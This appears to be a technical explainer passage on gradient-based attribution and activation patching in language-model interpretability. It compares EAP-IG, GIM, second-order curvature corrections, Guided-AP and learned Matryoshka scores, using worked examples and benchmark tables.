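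A less intrusive repair keeps the ordinary backward pass and averages its results over several points between the two prompts. Researchers call it EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and Hanna and colleagues introduced it in 2024. An edge runs from component a to component b, and Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, give its score as

score(a→b) = (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂input_b at xₖ · (out_a(x) − out_a(x′))

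Here out_a is the output of a, input_b is the input to b, and the points xₖ lie between the second prompt and the first. Five points is typical.

Averaging gradients along the path helps with saturation here, as in ordinary integrated gradients, and can also reveal redundancy. If the two equal attention scores in the last example rise together from the second prompt's values, the gradients are large in the middle of the path, and each score receives half of the joint effect. This happens only because the scores move together. If one moves while the other stays high, integrated gradients gives the effect of patching that score alone, which is close to zero.

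When the path runs between the two inputs, the formula's edge scores may not add up to the change in output, even with many steps. Ordinary integrated gradients doesn't have this weakness. The formula multiplies an average gradient by a component's total change, but a component in the middle of the network seldom changes in a straight line along that path.

Zhao and colleagues used EAP-IG to find out why two language models with 3 billion parameters output high confidence numbers for wrong answers. The second prompt replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, and L measured the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Keeping only 3,000 of more than 500,000 edges preserved most of that preference, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74–79% of it.

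Patching then contradicted some of the edge scores. In the Llama model, several fully connected layers (MLPs) near the input ranked in the top ten, but patching each one alone had no effect. Zhao and colleagues interpret these layers as relays rather than causes. The patches could also have had no effect because other layers supply the same information, or because the team patched only the final token, while an early layer may affect the output through the positions that hold the answer.

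### Keeping only the best-scoring edges

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests attribution scores by patching many edges at once. It keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces all the others with their values on a second prompt, and records how much of the original logit difference remains. It repeats this for circuits of increasing size and takes the area under the curve. Edin and colleagues report these scores, where higher is better:

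| Method | Average over 11 settings | GPT-2, names task | Qwen-2.5, names task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of each edge | not run | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Attribution patching, EAP-IG and GIM all take less compute than patching every edge exactly, which attribution patching is designed to approximate. Yet on Qwen-2.5, exact patching scores well below GIM, and on multiple choice it does no better than attribution patching. Measuring the effect of each edge exactly is evidently not enough to choose a good set of edges. On GPT-2, exact patching scored highest, so the gap depends on the model.

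The size of GIM's lead means less than it seems to. A score above 1 means the reduced circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a method leaves out edges that work against that answer. GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally on a second measure, which assesses how closely a circuit matches the full model's behavior and uses only the absolute size of the attribution scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, add that the area depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because the largest circuits contain nearly the whole model.

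GIM's repair to attention, the temperature change, doesn't seem to account for most of its advantage either. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's changes one at a time in a related test, which scores the input words and measures how much the prediction changes when the top-scoring words are removed. For Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without the layer-normalisation change and to 0.45 without halving at products, but only to 0.68 without the temperature change. The pattern is similar for most of the other models and datasets. The temperature change made a clear difference in a few cases, such as Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters on hate speech, where leaving it out lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50.

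The same test included older methods. On the yes-or-no questions with that Llama model, gradient×input scored 0.18, integrated gradients 0.20 and DeepLIFT 0.26. These methods were sometimes competitive elsewhere, and DeepLIFT had the best score for the larger Qwen model on Twitter sentiment. But they usually scored below GIM, which suggests that solving saturation one unit at a time, as DeepLIFT does, leaves much of the difficulty in language models unsolved.

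### Curvature in the rest of the network

A different account of the error came in June 2026. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of it comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the nonlinearity at the patched component. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M the output as a function of a. Then the error of attribution patching is

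M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so it measures how the slope changes as the activation changes, including the effects of all the later layers. The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Software can compute Hδ without building the whole matrix by running a second backward pass through the gradient computation.

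In the double-counting example, the query is 4x and the key is 5x, so the attention score is 20x² and its second derivative is 40. When x changes from 3 to 1, δ is −2. The gradient at x = 3 is 120, so the first-order estimate is 120 × (−2) = −240. The correction is ½ × 40 × (−2)² = 80, which brings the estimate to −160, the true change. GIM's halving gave −120.

A saturated softmax is harder to correct for. In the earlier example, where the true drop is 0.987, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.066 to 0.39, because the curvature at the starting point can't describe the whole S-shaped curve. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into several smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimate is 0.994.

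The method needs curvature. The first and second derivatives of a switched-off ReLU are both zero, so the correction would add nothing in the two-switch network. The method can help in language models because softmax and the usual activation functions are smooth and never completely flat.

To measure accuracy, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

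| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

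The correction works very well on the names task in two of these models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual questions, about 40–50% error remains even with five steps. Integrated gradients does no better on these questions, although both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output changes too abruptly for five or ten steps to capture, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way.

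Attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises its rank to 12th.

### How strong is the case against local fixes?

The evidence that local curvature doesn't matter is weaker than these error figures. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of single MLP neurons' activation functions. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang conclude from this that AtP\* and GIM, which they class as local methods, are structurally incomplete.

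Neither AtP\* nor GIM uses the curvature of an MLP neuron. AtP\* recomputes the attention softmax, and GIM changes the softmax, layer normalisation and products. The comparison doesn't test any of these operations, and AtP\* is missing from the table of errors because it works on different components.

The comparison also seems to leave out a factor. If a neuron receives z and returns f(z), the chain rule gives

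d²M/dz² = M′·f″(z) + M″·f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the derivatives of the output with respect to the neuron's own output. The local part of the curvature is therefore M′·f″(z). Zhang and Wang write the local correction as ½ f″(z)δ², without M′, so a neuron that hardly affects the output would get as large a correction as one that affects it strongly. That alone could produce a low correlation and very large errors.

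Another of their results suggests that most of the curvature for MLP neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function. The one-step correction removes 56–67% of the error when the patch changes the activation function's input, but only 2–7% when it changes the output. If later layers caused most of the curvature, the correction should help in both places. The evidence for later layers is much stronger for attention heads, where the correction removes 72–90% of the error.

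The correction also adds compute, since it takes one forward and two backward passes for each component. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so correcting every head should take more compute than patching every head exactly. Zhang and Wang report 2.4–28.7 GPU-hours per task for the largest models, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients applied to each head, but exact patching is the more relevant comparison.

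They propose to reduce the cost by correcting only doubtful estimates. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|)

In the double-counting example R is 80/240, or about 0.33, and in the saturated example it is about 4.9, a clear warning. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. R is informative, but calculating it requires δᵀHδ, which is itself the correction. R may be most useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

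### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

Four months later, the same two researchers and a colleague published *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). Their method, Guided-AP, is based on the observation that the errors for one prompt tend to have the same sign. It patches a small sample of components that covers both high and low estimates, then adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

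They tested it on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B with 256 patches per layer. Across three tasks, the average error was 17–26% lower than when they spent the same computing time only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B it was 14–18% lower, after they measured about 1% of the neurons. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error on the names task in Gemma nearly doubled.

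A common shift moves all the unmeasured estimates by the same amount, so a component whose estimate is far too low because of saturation still ranks below its neighbours. Consistent with this, both approaches found almost all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, and the improvement was in the average error over thousands of small ones.

A second version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, which could in principle correct the score of a component that gradients always miss. On factual questions, it reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75–79%. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because Zhang and colleagues had measured mainly components with large estimates. Where the method helped, it took between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the first measurements had used.

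In a smaller comparison on Gemma, Guided-AP also had lower errors than the second-order correction and than integrated gradients for each neuron. Using a few exact patches therefore gave more accurate estimates than using better derivatives, at least at the settings tested.

### Learning which parts to keep

*Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September 2026, trains a score for each component directly instead of estimating each component's individual effect. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards their values on a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. Because k varies, the same scores have to work for both small and large circuits.

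Arora and colleagues report that their method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. They also found that it did significantly better than single-component patching, gradient×input, integrated gradients, GIM and other learned masks. Their method's training closely resembles the benchmark, since both patch many components at once and reward a large logit difference. On a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, integrated gradients did about as well and sometimes better.

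The approach is related to gradient-based attribution. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives each component its gradient×input score minus an average. In expectation, that step is also a form of integrated gradients. In later steps, each component's update also depends on the other scores, because the gradient now comes from a model in which low-scoring components are already patched.

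That still doesn't guarantee credit for every redundant part. If either of two heads is enough, a circuit that contains the first works just as well without the second, so the second can rank low. The method avoids giving both heads zero, but its ranking may not show that either one is enough.

In their comparison of rankings, the gradient methods that did poorly on the benchmark disagreed with the learned scores mainly about MLP layers and largely agreed with them about attention heads. Attention self-repair could still contribute to this disagreement, because it distorts the scores of whatever feeds the queries and keys, including earlier MLPs. But a softmax problem alone would not fully explain the methods' failures. GIM's performance also suggests this, since it dropped only slightly without the temperature change.

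### One part at a time, or several

Some of the disagreement about causes is only about terminology. The softmax is downstream of a query, so the saturation that AtP\* corrects is also part of what Zhang and Wang call the response of the downstream network. The more fundamental disagreement is about what the scores should match.

AtP\*, the second-order correction and Guided-AP are all designed to estimate the effect of patching one component, whereas GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together. As expected from this design, GIM predicts single patches poorly, and Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate at this than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In the example with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, GIM's estimate of 0.25 for one score is about 25 times too large as a prediction of a single patch, but it is much closer than the ordinary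 gradient to half of the joint effect.

Activation patching, often called the gold standard, misses redundant components when it changes one component at a time, as occlusion does. If two heads supply the same information, patching either one alone has zero effect, so even a perfect estimate of that effect is zero. Better approximations to single patches can therefore recover features hidden by saturation, but they still miss features when another component supplies the same information.

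Single patches can also give components too much credit. When Zhao and colleagues patched the top ten components in their Qwen model one at a time, the drops added up to about 20.3, twice the full signal of about 10. Patching all ten together lowered the signal by only 8.5. This is the opposite of redundancy, because components that depend on one another, like two inputs that are both necessary, each get credit for the same loss.

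Edin and colleagues say that the right target depends on whether the change would affect several attention scores or only one, and they admit that GIM assumes it affects all of them. Testing every combination would settle this but take far too many runs.

It is still practical to patch a few well-chosen groups of components. The best candidates are components that score highly under EAP-IG or GIM but show no effect when patched alone, such as the early MLP layers in the Llama confidence study. Patching those layers together, at every position in the prompt, would help to show whether they back each other up or their high scores are false positives.
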